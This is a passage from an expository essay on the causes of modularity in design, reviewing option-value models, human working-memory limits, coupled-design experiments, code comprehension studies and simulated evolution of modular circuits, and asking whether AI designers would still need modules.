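Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, subtract from the value of modularity the cost of creating each module and the cost of setting the design rules that let the modules work together. The second cost usually rises with the number of modules. Suppose that interfaces and testing cost 0.04*S* per module. Then 25 modules cost *S*, leaving a net value of *S*. Redesigning an integral system is worth at most 0.4*S*, so the firm could accept a modular system that performed somewhat worse than the integral one from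 the start. But 100 modules would cost 4*S* and be worth 4*S*, leaving no net value.

If each module costs *c*, the net value is 0.4*S*√*n* − *cn*, which is highest when *n* = (0.2*S*/*c*)². Halving the cost per module therefore quadruples the best number of modules. Gamba and Fusari point out that designers must know all the dependencies in a system before they write its design rules, and that finding them takes research. A designer who could track more dependencies would presumably do this research at lower cost, so by this argument it should make more and smaller modules, whereas the bounded-cognition explanation predicts fewer and larger ones.

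The factor of √*n* depends heavily on the assumption that the modules' values are uncorrelated, which Rodrigues and Armada consider unrealistic. If every pair of modules has a correlation of *ρ* and the variance of the whole stays the same, the factor becomes √(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). With 25 modules and a correlation of 0.2, splitting the system roughly doubles the value of a redesign instead of multiplying it by five. At that correlation, the factor would never exceed 2.24, however many modules there were. If one AI model designed every module, a single misconception could spoil many of them, which would raise the correlation.

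Modules also differ in how easy they are to replace. Clark and Baldwin call a module visible if it embodies design rules that other modules must follow, and hidden if decisions within it don't affect the others. Designers can freely replace hidden modules, but replacing a visible one may mean changing everything that depends on it. Cai and Sullivan argue in *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design* that Clark and Baldwin's model omits an important part of this cost, because it doesn't count the indirect effects when one change leads to another.

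Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, had earlier applied the option model to Parnas's indexing program, and their results agreed with his conclusions. Cai and Sullivan then wrote software that works out the dependencies in a design from a logical description of it. Tests on the indexing program and a larger web system revealed oversights in the dependency tables that researchers had published for them. Evidently, even careful people had made mistakes in small models they were studying closely. A designer with a larger memory might avoid such mistakes, but the task is demanding for software too, taking from minutes to several hours on models as small as the indexing program.

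### Coupling and the rate of improvement

The option calculation covers one round of redesign, while *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models many. In the model, a technology has *n* components, each with a cost, and a change to any component affects *d* components, including itself. Each step picks a component at random and draws new random costs for the *d* components that component affects. The model keeps the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise restores the old ones.

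In the long run, the total cost after *t* attempts is proportional to *t*^(−1/(*γd*)), where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. Halving the cost therefore requires multiplying the total number of attempts by 2^(*γd*). If *γ* is 1, the number of attempts has to double when each component affects only itself, rise 16-fold when each affects four components, and rise about a thousandfold when each affects ten. The number grows this quickly because all the new costs in a cluster have to be low at the same time, as when several dials of Simon's safe click only as a group.

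The number of components doesn't affect this long-run rate, although a larger system takes longer to reach it. A system can grow very large and still improve as fast as a small one, as long as each part still affects only a few others. If every part affected every other, *d* would grow with the system, and improvement would soon almost stop.

A few tightly coupled parts can have the same effect. When some components affect more parts than others, each component improves mainly through the smallest change that affects it, meaning the one that involves the fewest parts. The component whose smallest change involves the most parts improves most slowly and eventually accounts for most of the cost. In one simulated design with seven components, one component could improve only through changes that involved at least four parts, while no other needed more than two. The total cost stayed flat for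 long periods and fell sharply whenever that component improved. Making the rest of the design more modular would have done little to reduce the cost.

McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better than this random search by drawing on science, engineering and earlier designs, and that *γ* partly reflects how effective inventors are. Since the exponent depends on *γ* multiplied by *d*, a designer good enough to halve *γ* could double the coupling and still improve its product at the old rate, or keep the coupling low and improve it faster. A better designer can therefore manage an integral design more easily, but still improves the product more slowly with one. McNerney and colleagues suggested testing the model by comparing the dependencies in real technologies with their cost histories, but expected this to be difficult because *γ* is hard to measure separately.

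### Dividing too finely

These calculations leave out what happens if the designer puts the boundaries in the wrong places. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) simulated firms that each made 30 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions' true structure was five modules of six decisions each, with strong dependencies inside each module and a few weak ones between modules. The firms didn't know this, and divided the decisions into anywhere from one to 30 modules. In each period, each module's team tried reversing one decision and kept the change if its own module performed better, regardless of the effect on the others.

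After 100 periods, firms with the correct five modules had an average score of 0.680. Those with a single module scored 0.663, while those with 30 fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Firms with three or six modules did about as well as those with five. But with 10 or more, teams kept making changes that helped their own module and damaged another team's. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who don't know the right division should err towards too few modules. That also held when firms could copy modules from one another in addition to making their own changes. But when copying was the only way to improve, too many modules did less harm than too few.

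Intel's Itanium processor had the same problem. Teams designed its modules separately, and when they first fitted the modules together, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Later, engineers who sped up slow signals in one module kept disrupting the timing in others, and a single change could affect the work of several hundred people.

In Simon's watchmaker model, making the subassemblies too small did very little harm, because Hora already knew which parts belonged together. Ethiraj and Levinthal's teams did not know this, and each could see only its own module. A single designer with a large memory could check how each change affected the whole system before accepting it, however many modules the system had, and so would avoid most of the harm from making modules too small.

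A designer that works much faster might not need modules. When Ethiraj and Levinthal ran their simulation for 1,000 periods, the undivided firms reached a performance of 0.685, slightly above the level at which the five-module firms had stopped improving. The undivided firms tried one change per period while the five-module firms tried five, so much of the modules' advantage was probably speed. The general pattern was similar, though slower, when only one module could change in each period. In this simulation, a designer who could make ten times as many attempts in the same time would have had little reason to divide the problem.

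### When the arguments lapse

Baldwin and Clark (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, list the conditions under which a design process creates options. Among other things, its outcome must be uncertain in advance, people must be able to rank the outcomes afterwards, and the process must cost something. A designer who could predict exactly how each redesign would turn out would make only the good ones and would not need the right to reject bad ones. That right would also be worthless if nobody could tell whether a new module was better than the old one.

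The option argument also does not apply to a system that nobody will ever revise, such as a short program that converts one set of files and is then deleted. Parnas's argument from change does not apply to such a system either, unless the system is big enough to need many corrections before it first works.

A harder case is a system so easy to redesign that its owner can replace all of it whenever the requirements change. Parnas's index may already be one, since a current coding agent could probably rewrite it each time. The option model gives a rough idea of the limits. If a designer made independent redesigns of an integral system and kept the best, it would need 27 complete redesigns to gain the 2*S* that comes from one attempt at each of 25 modules. That might be practical if an AI agent did the work, but matching 100 modules would take about 18,000 redesigns, and the number grows exponentially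 with the number of modules. These numbers would be much smaller if the modules were correlated or the designer learned from each attempt. But each redesign also has to be tested, and a complete rewrite means testing everything that users rely on, including the parts that already worked.

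## Experiments with people solving design problems

Three kinds of experiment bear on how much a designer's memory matters in practice, which the arguments from search, change and divided work don't show. Psychologists have measured how much people can hold in mind. Engineering researchers have timed volunteers on small design problems with and without coupling, and other researchers have tested whether programmers understand modular code better.

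### Chunks and the limits of human memory

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, reported that people can usually repeat about seven items after hearing them once. They managed about nine binary digits or five short English words, although a word carries far more information than a binary digit. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

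Practice makes the chunks larger. A beginner at Morse code first hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, and eventually whole words. Sidney Smith, whose experiment Miller describes, trained himself to turn groups of binary digits into single numbers as he heard them, so that 101 became 5. He could then repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks to someone who recognises each group.

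Many psychologists now put the limit of working memory nearer four chunks, a figure that Nelson Cowan proposed after reviewing a wide range of experiments. In the study *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who couldn't silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, however long the list was. Other psychologists still defend six or seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a test that usually gives a limit of about four with one that usually gives a higher limit, and found that the results differed by only one unit. They suggest that people doing the first test use one unit to keep the procedure in mind.

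Designers also need to work out how things affect one another, which is harder than remembering a list. For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), a team led by the psychologist Graeme Halford asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a three-variable interaction, for example, the extra benefit of fertiliser in wet soil might depend on the temperature. People can't easily split such a problem into smaller ones, because the effect of each variable depends on the others. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. Their confidence fell too, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked.

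Chunking helps explain how people with limited working memory can design a car. An engineer can treat the gearbox as one chunk while deciding where to put it, and design its gears later. This works only if the gearbox has a simple interface. If every gear affected the suspension, the engineer would have to keep thinking about the gears while designing the suspension. Expertise might reduce the need for modules, since an engineer who has built many examples of an integral design may come to treat the whole design as one chunk.

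### Tuning a coupled system by hand

For *The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design* (2002), Frey and Hirschi paid twelve people to solve problems on a computer. Each problem had two to five sliders and as many gauges, and the participant had to bring every gauge into a target range covering 5% of its scale. The sliders stood for the choices a designer makes, and the gauges for what the product has to do. The gauges changed only when the participant pressed a button, much as an engineer learns the effect of a change only by running a test. Participants could not use pens, paper or calculators.

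In an uncoupled problem, each slider moved one gauge. In a coupled problem, every slider could move every gauge. One of the three-variable problems worked like this:

| | Slider 1 | Slider 2 | Slider 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gauge 1** | 0.683 | −0.658 | 0.317 |
| **Gauge 2** | 0.658 | 0.366 | −0.658 |
| **Gauge 3** | 0.317 | 0.658 | 0.683 |

Raising slider 1 by one unit raises the three gauges by 0.683, 0.658 and 0.317. A volunteer who uses this slider to correct the first gauge therefore also moves the other two. The volunteers never saw these numbers and had to discover the effects by moving the sliders.

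Coupling made little difference in problems with two variables, which took volunteers 24 seconds on average when uncoupled and 40 seconds when coupled. As the number of variables grew, the time for uncoupled problems rose linearly, but each extra variable in a coupled problem multiplied the time by about 3.4. Frey and Hirschi limited the problems to five variables because so many people had become frustrated and given up in trials with six.

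The volunteers' methods changed too. On uncoupled problems they set one slider, then the next. On coupled problems with two variables, they moved each slider once to see what it did and then headed fairly directly for the target. With three or more variables, most seemed to try one slider after another, looking for any move that brought the gauges closer, and almost half the moves in a typical attempt made things worse. Some volunteers instead treated the coupled problem, in effect, as if it had modules. They concentrated on two sliders and two gauges, got those right while the others were far off, and then made a large change elsewhere and started again.

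Frey and Hirschi attribute this change to the limits of memory. Four numbers describe a coupled system with two variables, which is within Miller's limit, but a system with three variables needs nine. This explanation is plausible, but the times don't clearly support it. If people ran out of memory between two variables and three, we would expect an unusually large jump there, but the same factor of 3.4 fits the whole range. Frey and Hirschi say they have no adequate explanation for this and suspect a coincidence.

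The volunteers still did far better than blind guessing, because they could see when they were getting closer. If each gauge were equally likely to land anywhere on its scale, it would be in its target range one time in twenty, so each extra variable would multiply the time by about 20. For Simon's safe, each dial that gives no sign when it is set correctly multiplies the time by 100.

A computer that has the numbers in such a table can solve the problem in roughly *n*³ operations for *n* variables. Going from two variables to five multiplies the computer's work by about 16, and the volunteers' time by 39. If both patterns continued from five variables to ten, the computer's work would rise 8-fold and a person's time about 450-fold. Someone who took 40 seconds to solve a problem with two coupled variables would then need more than eight days for ten. This extrapolates well beyond the data,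 and most people would probably never finish, given the volunteers who gave up at six variables.

Frey and Hirschi were testing a theory called Axiomatic Design, in which the independence of a product's functions is a basic principle. One of its theorems is that manufacturers can't make a product if the design or the manufacturing process is coupled. The volunteers' success with small coupled problems counts against such strong claims, and Frey and Hirschi add that coupled designs are sometimes cheaper or physically simpler. They conclude that the need to avoid coupling comes from "practical necessity due to human cognitive limitations".

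### Whether a better solver would escape the penalty

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. All the problems were linear, so moving a slider twice as far has twice the effect, wherever the other sliders are. Anyone who knows this can learn the whole system by moving each slider once and recording how the gauges change. In a five-variable problem, five moves reveal all 25 numbers, and a little algebra then gives the answer. The solver needs to press the button only six times.

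That method requires keeping track of 25 numbers, which would fit on a sheet of paper. The volunteers had no paper, so the experiment measured how coupling affects people who can rely only on memory. Engineers have had notebooks for centuries, and for decades they have had computers that solve linear systems with thousands of variables. They still build modular cars and programs, which suggests that difficulty with linear coupling isn't the main reason they do so today.

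Better feedback might have helped as much as paper. Frey and Hirschi chose tables of numbers in which all the sliders were equally powerful and no two had overlapping effects. In such systems, each slider has one position that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the gauges and their targets, wherever the other sliders are. A volunteer who could see this sum on the screen could have set the sliders one at a time. In a linear system with overlapping effects, the volunteer would have had to go through the sliders several times.

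Many real design problems are not linear, and for some of them no such shortcut is known. Suppose each of *n* parts comes in two versions, and each pair of choices raises or lowers the machine's performance by some amount. In the worst cases, every known method for finding the best combination takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. Mathematicians have not proved that a fast method is impossible, and designers can often settle for a good combination instead of the best one. But the computer's advantage on linear problems may not carry over to such problems.

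How much an AI designer gains therefore depends on the kind of coupling. If it has a method like the one for linear systems, it could handle hundreds of coupled variables, which no unaided person could manage, and would have little reason to separate them. If its time also grows exponentially with the number of variables, extra speed helps as little as it did with Simon's safe. If each added variable multiplied the time by 3.4, as it did for the volunteers, a designer a thousand times faster could handle only five or six more variables in the same time.

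The experiment also covers only one stage of design, adjusting a system that somebody else laid out. The volunteers had no chance to choose a modular design over a coupled one. Their times show why a person might want to avoid coupling, but they don't measure how often designers avoid it for that reason.

### What teamwork adds

Grogan and de Weck (2016), in *Collaboration and complexity*, repeated the experiment with ten groups of three volunteers, most of them graduate engineering students. Each group did 42 tasks, of which 27 were for one person and the rest for two or three people working together. In the team tasks, each person controlled some of the sliders and saw some of the gauges. Teammates could talk but couldn't see one another's screens, and the screens showed no numbers. The median times were:

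| Task | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 uncoupled variables | 14 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 6 uncoupled variables | 28 seconds | – | 85 seconds |
| 2 coupled variables | 14 seconds | 31 seconds | – |
| 3 coupled variables | 37 seconds | 128 seconds | 132 seconds |
| 4 coupled variables | 106 seconds | 341 seconds | 653 seconds |

Each extra coupled variable multiplied the time by about 2.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.56 to 3.18, which excludes Frey and Hirschi's 3.4. Grogan and de Weck suggest that people did better because the gauges now responded as soon as they released a slider. If so, part of the slowdown from coupling comes from slow feedback, and a designer with a larger memory would still have to wait for test results. The extrapolation is also uncertain, since a ten-variable problem would take about 190 times as long as a five-variable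 one with the smaller factor, but about 450 times as long with the larger.

Adding people made every kind of task slower. After adjusting for practice and other differences, Grogan and de Weck found that the time for coupled tasks grew as the number of people to the power 1.45. Three people therefore took about five times as long as one and used about fifteen times as many person-hours. Even uncoupled tasks took three people nearly three times as long, because one person's slider could move a gauge on another person's screen. The effect of adding people was about the same regardless of the number of variables.

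Three people have roughly three times as much working memory as one, but the extra memory didn't help here because each person lacked information the others had. Several AI agents that each see only part of a design could have the same problem, which supports the argument from divided work.

The size of the effect would probably be quite different outside the laboratory. The teams couldn't divide a task into separate pieces or draw on specialist knowledge, which are two of the main reasons for having a team, so Grogan and de Weck regard their figures as an upper limit on the burden of collaboration in real design work. AI agents could also send one another exact readings for every gauge, which the volunteers couldn't do.

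People differed in how badly coupling affected them. In Grogan and de Weck's statistical model, the factor for each extra coupled variable was typically between 2.6 and 3.1, depending on the person or team. Grogan later examined such differences among 40 design groups in *Perception of Complexity in Engineering Design*, and mentions limited working memory as one thing that may increase the effort of solving complex problems. Researchers could test this by measuring people's working memories and checking whether those with larger ones lost less time to coupling, but neither slider experiment did so. If the link proved weak even in people, there would be less reason to expect a large memory to free an AI designer from the slowdown.

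### Whether modular code helps programmers

Programming experiments are closer to real design work, though their results are harder to interpret. In *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension*, Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981) gave 48 experienced programmers a twenty-question quiz about a program. The program came in eight versions, with four different structures, each with and without comments. One structure was undivided, and another used abstract data types, which are modules that hide how some data is stored, like the line-storage module in Parnas's index.

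Programmers who read the version with abstract data types did significantly better than those who read any other version, including the two that divided the program in different ways. Where the program was divided mattered, as Parnas had argued. But each of the eight versions had only about six programmers, and programmers vary a great deal. Derek Jones, who writes about software research on his blog *The Shape of Code*, says that in experiments on programming techniques, differences between people usually have the largest effect, practice the next largest, and the technique being tested the smallest.

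*A Large Scale Empirical Study of the Impact of Spaghetti Code* (2020) combined three studies, with 24, 30 and 79 participants, of how bad structure affects people's understanding of code. The studies covered tangled "spaghetti code" and the "Blob", a single oversized module that does most of a program's work. One instance of either had little effect on understanding. With two instances of the same kind, people took significantly longer, put in more effort and gave fewer correct answers.

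This fits the bounded-cognition explanation, since people might be able to keep one tangle in mind but not two. If so, a reader with a larger memory would handle more tangles before its performance suffered. But two tangles also mean more code to search through, which would slow down any reader, whatever its memory, and the studies don't separate the two causes.

Modules can also make very small programs harder to follow. In *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 beginners as they worked out what short programs would print. Each program had two versions, one with all the steps together and one with some of them moved into a separate method, a block of code that the program runs by calling its name. The separate method cut the time people spent on the relevant lines by 70% to 79% in two of the eight tasks, but more than doubled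 it in three others.

Putting code in a separate method helped with tasks such as calculating a factorial, where the method's name could replace several lines of reasoning. It hurt with tasks such as finding the area of a square, where people looked back and forth between the line that called the method and the method itself, which contained a single multiplication. This happened even when the method had a clear name. Da Costa and colleagues also surveyed 58 other beginners, many of whom said they preferred the divided versions, but people's preferences did not always match the versions that helped them.

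The participants were beginners and the programs were only about ten lines long, so the percentages probably don't apply to professional work. Still, the results show that a module both hinders and helps the reader, and that it helps more when the code inside is hard to follow. For a reader with a much larger working memory, a module of several hundred lines might be as easy to follow as calculating the area of a square is for a person. Dividing the module further would then help that reader little, although it might still help people who had to read the same code.

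## Simulated evolution of circuits and networks

Simulated evolution makes circuits without a designer. A program starts with a population of random circuits. In each of thousands of generations, it tests every circuit and copies the better ones with small random changes. The procedure has no working memory, so any modules that appear must have a cause other than cognitive limits. Researchers can also use the method to test Simon's claim that evolution favours hierarchies.

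Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that simulated evolution of neural networks, hardware and software has nearly always produced systems that people can't divide into parts and find hard to understand. Non-modular designs are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there are so many ways to link modules that one of them almost always improves performance.

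That is roughly what we would expect from a process without a mind if the bounded-cognition explanation is right. But evolution also produced living things, which are full of modules, such as organs and the separable parts of proteins. Biologists have therefore looked for conditions that were missing from the simulations.

### One goal or two

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, found one such condition. They evolved circuits of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1, and engineers can build any logic function from enough of them. Each circuit had four inputs, and its goal was to compute

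(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W),

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A circuit's score was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right answer.

To measure modularity, Kashtan and Alon began with a standard score called *Q*. For a network divided into modules,

*Q* = Σ [*l*ₛ/*L* − (*d*ₛ/2*L*)²],

where *L* is the number of connections in the network, *l*ₛ is the number inside module *s*, and *d*ₛ is the total number of connection ends on that module's nodes. The first term is the share of all connections that fall inside the module. The second is the share that would fall there if the same nodes had random connections. A program looks for the division with the highest *Q*. Two equal halves with no connections between them give 2 × (½ − ¼) = 0.5, and ten such groups give 0.9.

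Even a random network scores above zero, because some division will suit it by chance. Kashtan and Alon therefore rescaled the score:

*Q*ₘ = (*Q* − *Q*ᵣ)/(*Q*ₘₐₓ − *Q*ᵣ).

Here *Q*ᵣ is the average for random networks with the same numbers of nodes and connections, and *Q*ₘₐₓ is the highest value for such networks. A *Q*ₘ near 0 means a network is no more modular than a random one, and a *Q*ₘ of 1 means it is as modular as its size allows.

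In some runs the goal never changed. In others it alternated every 20 generations between the original and (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W). Kashtan and Alon call these alternating goals "modularly varying" because they combine the same subgoals in different ways.

| | Fixed goal | AND and OR alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced a perfect circuit | 36 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Typical time needed | about 9,000 generations | about 1,400 generations |
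| Most common size | 10 gates | 11 gates |
| Modularity (*Q*ₘ) | 0.12 | 0.54 |

Kashtan and Alon found the circuits evolved under the fixed goal hard to understand. The circuits evolved under alternating goals had two XOR modules, which matched the textbook design, and a third module that combined their outputs.

A modular circuit for the fixed goal doesn't need the extra gate. The textbook XOR takes four NAND gates and an AND takes two, so a circuit made of two XORs and an AND also needs only ten. An OR takes three, which accounts for the eleventh gate. Evolution under the fixed goal probably didn't find the modular ten-gate circuit because there were so many non-modular ones of the same size.

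A second system, a neural network, gave a similar but weaker result. It took an eight-pixel "retina" as input and determined whether there was an object on both the left and the right. *Q*ₘ was 0.15 when this goal was fixed and 0.35 when the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right".

Kashtan and Alon also tried switching between unrelated goals, which did not produce modules. Kashtan and colleagues later described the usual result of such switching as "evolutionary confusion", in which the population does badly at every goal. When Kashtan and Alon stopped changing the goal for circuits that were already modular, and favoured small circuits, the modularity disappeared within tens of generations.

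So modules can arise without a designer of limited mental capacity, which means they aren't useful only to such designers. But they can disappear again when the goal stays fixed and there is pressure for compactness. The nearest equivalent in engineering is a program that someone optimises for size and never expects to revise. Parnas's argument that modules make programs easier to change also gives little reason to use them in that case.

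### Why alternating goals favour modules

The modular circuits for the two goals differ by only a couple of connections. If the two XOR modules output *a* and *b*, three more gates can compute *a* OR *b* when the first receives *a* at both inputs, the second receives *b* at both inputs, and the third receives the outputs of the first two. Switching one input of the first gate from *a* to *b*, and one input of the second from *b* to *a*, turns the OR into an AND.

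When the goal switches to AND, the old circuit is still right for 8 of the 16 inputs. After either of those changes it is right for 12, and after both it is right for all 16. Each correct step visibly improves the circuit, as with the clicking dials of Simon's safe, so a population can adapt well within 20 generations. In a tangled circuit, one gate may help compute both XORs, and a new goal may require many changes at once. After each switch, the descendants of modular circuits tend to recover first and so leave the most copies.

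This explanation depends on evolution being able to make only small changes between goal switches. An engineer could redraw an 11-gate circuit from scratch every time the goal changed, just as a coding agent could rewrite Parnas's index, and would not need the two designs to be similar. A designer who expects a change can also prepare for it before it first happens, whereas the circuits went through about 70 switches, one every 20 generations, in the 1,400 generations it took to find a perfect solution.

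Alternating goals also made evolution faster, which is surprising because a changing goal should be harder to reach. Kashtan and colleagues explain this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. In its smallest version, a system turns two inputs into two outputs. The first output is *a*₁ times the first input plus *a*₂ times the second, and evolution adjusts these connection strengths. Errors reduce fitness a lot, while strong connections reduce it slightly, by a small number *ε* times the sum of the squared strengths.

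Suppose the first goal is that inputs of 1 and 1 should give a first output of 1. Any strengths with *a*₁ + *a*₂ = 1 will do, and ½ and ½ have the smallest sum of squares, ½, compared with 1 for a single connection of full strength. This solution isn't modular, because the output depends on both inputs. The second goal is that inputs of 1 and −1 should give 1, so *a*₁ − *a*₂ = 1, and the strengths with the smallest sum of squares are ½ and −½. Only *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ = 0 satisfy both goals. That solution is modular, and its sum of squares is twice that of the best solution to either goal alone.

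With a fixed goal, the system quickly reaches some pair of strengths that adds up to 1. From there, only the tiny cost pushes it towards the best pair. The system approaches a sum of 1 at a rate of 2(2 + *ε*), then moves towards the best pair at a rate of 2*ε*, which is about 200 times slower if *ε* is 0.01. If the goals alternate rapidly, a pair that suits one goal is wrong for the other, so there is always an error to correct. The slowest rate is then 2(1 + *ε*), about 100 times faster than the slow movement under a fixed goal.

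The model is only an analogy for the circuits, because its fixed-goal system finds good answers early and is slow only to reach its most economical form. Circuits evolving under a fixed goal can get stuck much earlier, on plateaus where no small change improves the score. A new goal can turn such a plateau into a slope. In simulations of logic circuits, the speed-up from varying the goal grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time evolution needed under a fixed goal. If that pattern holds generally, a goal that takes 100 times as long to reach when fixed takes only about four times as long when goals vary.

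In the model, alternating between goals favours whatever solution they share, modular or not. Kashtan and colleagues found that if two goals share a non-modular solution, the system quickly evolves towards it. Changing requirements therefore produce modules only if they keep dividing into the same subproblems. This is close to Parnas's point that a module helps only with the kind of change its designer anticipated.

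### Specialisation and search strategy

Many traits of living things don't seem to face goals that switch back and forth. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) gives the example of the genes that lay out a fruit fly's segments. These genes form a robust module, yet the demands on the segments are unlikely to still be fluctuating. Environments change, but nobody knows how often they change in a modular way.

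Some evidence from nature supports varying goals as a cause of modularity. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, which Kashtan and Alon co-wrote, reports that bacteria in changeable places such as soil tend to have more modular metabolic networks than parasites that live inside cells. But Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out that bacteria in changeable places must also be able to produce several patterns of gene activity, and their simulations suggest that this requirement alone could create modules.

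One study simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on or off. For 500 generations, a network's fitness depended on how reliably it returned to one pattern of active genes after random disturbances. For the next 1,500 generations, it also had to be able to settle into a second pattern, in which five genes were the same and five were reversed. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, and the modules tended to separate the five shared genes from the five that differed. If the two groups are connected, genes that have to change can disturb genes that have to stay the same. When all ten genes differed between the patterns, modularity did not increase, although the networks could still produce both patterns.

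Many products have to do several partly overlapping jobs. A program that runs on both phones and desktop computers needs some code that is shared and some that is specific to each. The two kinds of code can interfere with each other no matter who wrote them, although a designer with a large memory might be better at noticing the interference and working around it.

Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) had trouble reproducing this result with a different search method. In *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, they used a standard genetic algorithm that always kept the ten best networks, and modularity fell when they added the second pattern. It rose again when they stopped automatically keeping the best networks and made selection less competitive. They also took 40 networks that scored very well but weren't very modular, and deleted every connection between the two groups of genes. This improved 24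 of them. Often the connections could be deleted one at a time with the score rising at each step, but the algorithm hadn't found that sequence.

In that study, modularity also seemed to depend on random fluctuations in the scores, which came from testing each network on a small sample of disturbances. *Resolving Anomalies in the Behaviour of a Modularity Inducing Problem Domain* (Qin, Gedeon and McKay, 2021) removed the fluctuations by calculating each network's average result over all 1,024 possible disturbances. The networks became about as modular as before, so the original finding does not depend on the fluctuations. How strongly the search favours the best-scoring networks may still matter. If this also matters for AI designers, one that accepts only the best-scoring version at each step could miss a modular design that is both simpler and better, however much it can remember.

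### Charging for connections

Penalizing connections can produce modules even when the goal never changes. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used the retina task with the goal fixed at "left and right". They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, selecting for performance alone in 50 runs and also penalizing connections in another 50. The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections, and it affected only a quarter of the comparisons between networks.

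The median *Q* was 0.42 with the penalty on connections and 0.18 without it. These are raw scores, so they can't be compared with the *Q*ₘ values above. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The networks evolved with the penalty also did the task better, with a median score of 100% instead of 98%, perhaps because evolution had fewer connections to adjust.

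Networks that evolved with a penalty for wiring also adapted much faster to a new goal. When Clune and colleagues took perfect networks and changed the goal to "left or right", those evolved with the penalty needed 3 generations to become perfect again, and the others needed 65. In the opposite direction, the figures were 12 and 222.5. The penalized networks had never needed to adapt to a new goal before, so their flexibility was a by-product of the penalty. An AI designer that tried only to save on wiring might likewise produce machines that are easy to modify.

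To see why the cost had this effect, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed at every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favour modules. However, nearly all of the lowest-cost perfect networks were modular. Part of this is statistical, since networks with fewer connections tend to be more modular even without evolution. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* describes 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, none of them evolved or given a task, and those with fewer connections tended to be both more modular and more hierarchical. But the cost also has to affect which networks survive. When mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, and cost played no part in selection, the networks ended up neither sparser nor more modular.

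In Kashtan and colleagues' model, by contrast, a penalty on connections pushed the system away from the modular solution. The penalty was on squared strength, so two connections of strength ½ incurred half the penalty of one connection of strength 1. This rewards spreading a function over several connections, whereas a penalty on each connection, or on its length, rewards removing connections. Chip and cable makers' costs depend mainly on the number and length of connections.

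The result has held up in several other settings. A separate group found that connection costs made evolved networks on computer chips more modular, and according to a 2022 review, *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems*, giving the cost more weight increased the effect. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that had to learn which foods were poisonous in summer and which in winter. Networks evolved with a connection cost were more modular, and they learned faster and forgot less when the season changed. Ellefsen and colleagues write that modularly varying goals, by contrast, produce modularity only when the goals change at certain rates, and have failed to do so with some types of network.

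Two more recent studies suggest that modularity can also depend on the task and the search method. *Towards Understanding the Link Between Modularity and Performance in Neural Networks* (2022) used NEAT, an algorithm that evolves a network's layout and connection strengths, on tasks learned by trial and error from rewards. Modularity rose significantly during training. The researchers took this as a sign that modular networks have an advantage, but the increase could also be a side effect of how NEAT adds nodes and connections.

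The other study, *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), evolved reservoirs to predict chaotic systems. Reservoirs are networks whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the output. Selection for accuracy alone reduced connection cost, but modularity stayed within a narrow band, and within that band the lowest connection cost was about the same at every level of modularity. In the retina task, by contrast, the networks with the lowest connection cost were the most modular. Penalizing connection cost may therefore do less to increase modularity when accuracy already requires a particular structure.

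Qin and colleagues doubt that connection costs explain much of the modularity in living things. Too strong a cost leaves tiny networks that don't work, and too weak a cost has no effect, yet nature has no obvious way to set so many different costs correctly. The algorithm in Clune and colleagues' experiment avoided this difficulty by comparing networks across the whole population. Natural selection can't do this, but engineers can, and Qin and colleagues have little doubt that the method is useful to them. For an AI designer, the low cost of connections in software is therefore a bigger problem than this objection.

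### How the changes are made

The way mutations change connection strengths can be enough to produce modules, without varying goals or penalties for connections. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) compares two rules. Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander and colleagues also tried multiplying the strength by a random number. They consider this more realistic because when several mutations affect how tightly two molecules bind, their effects roughly multiply.

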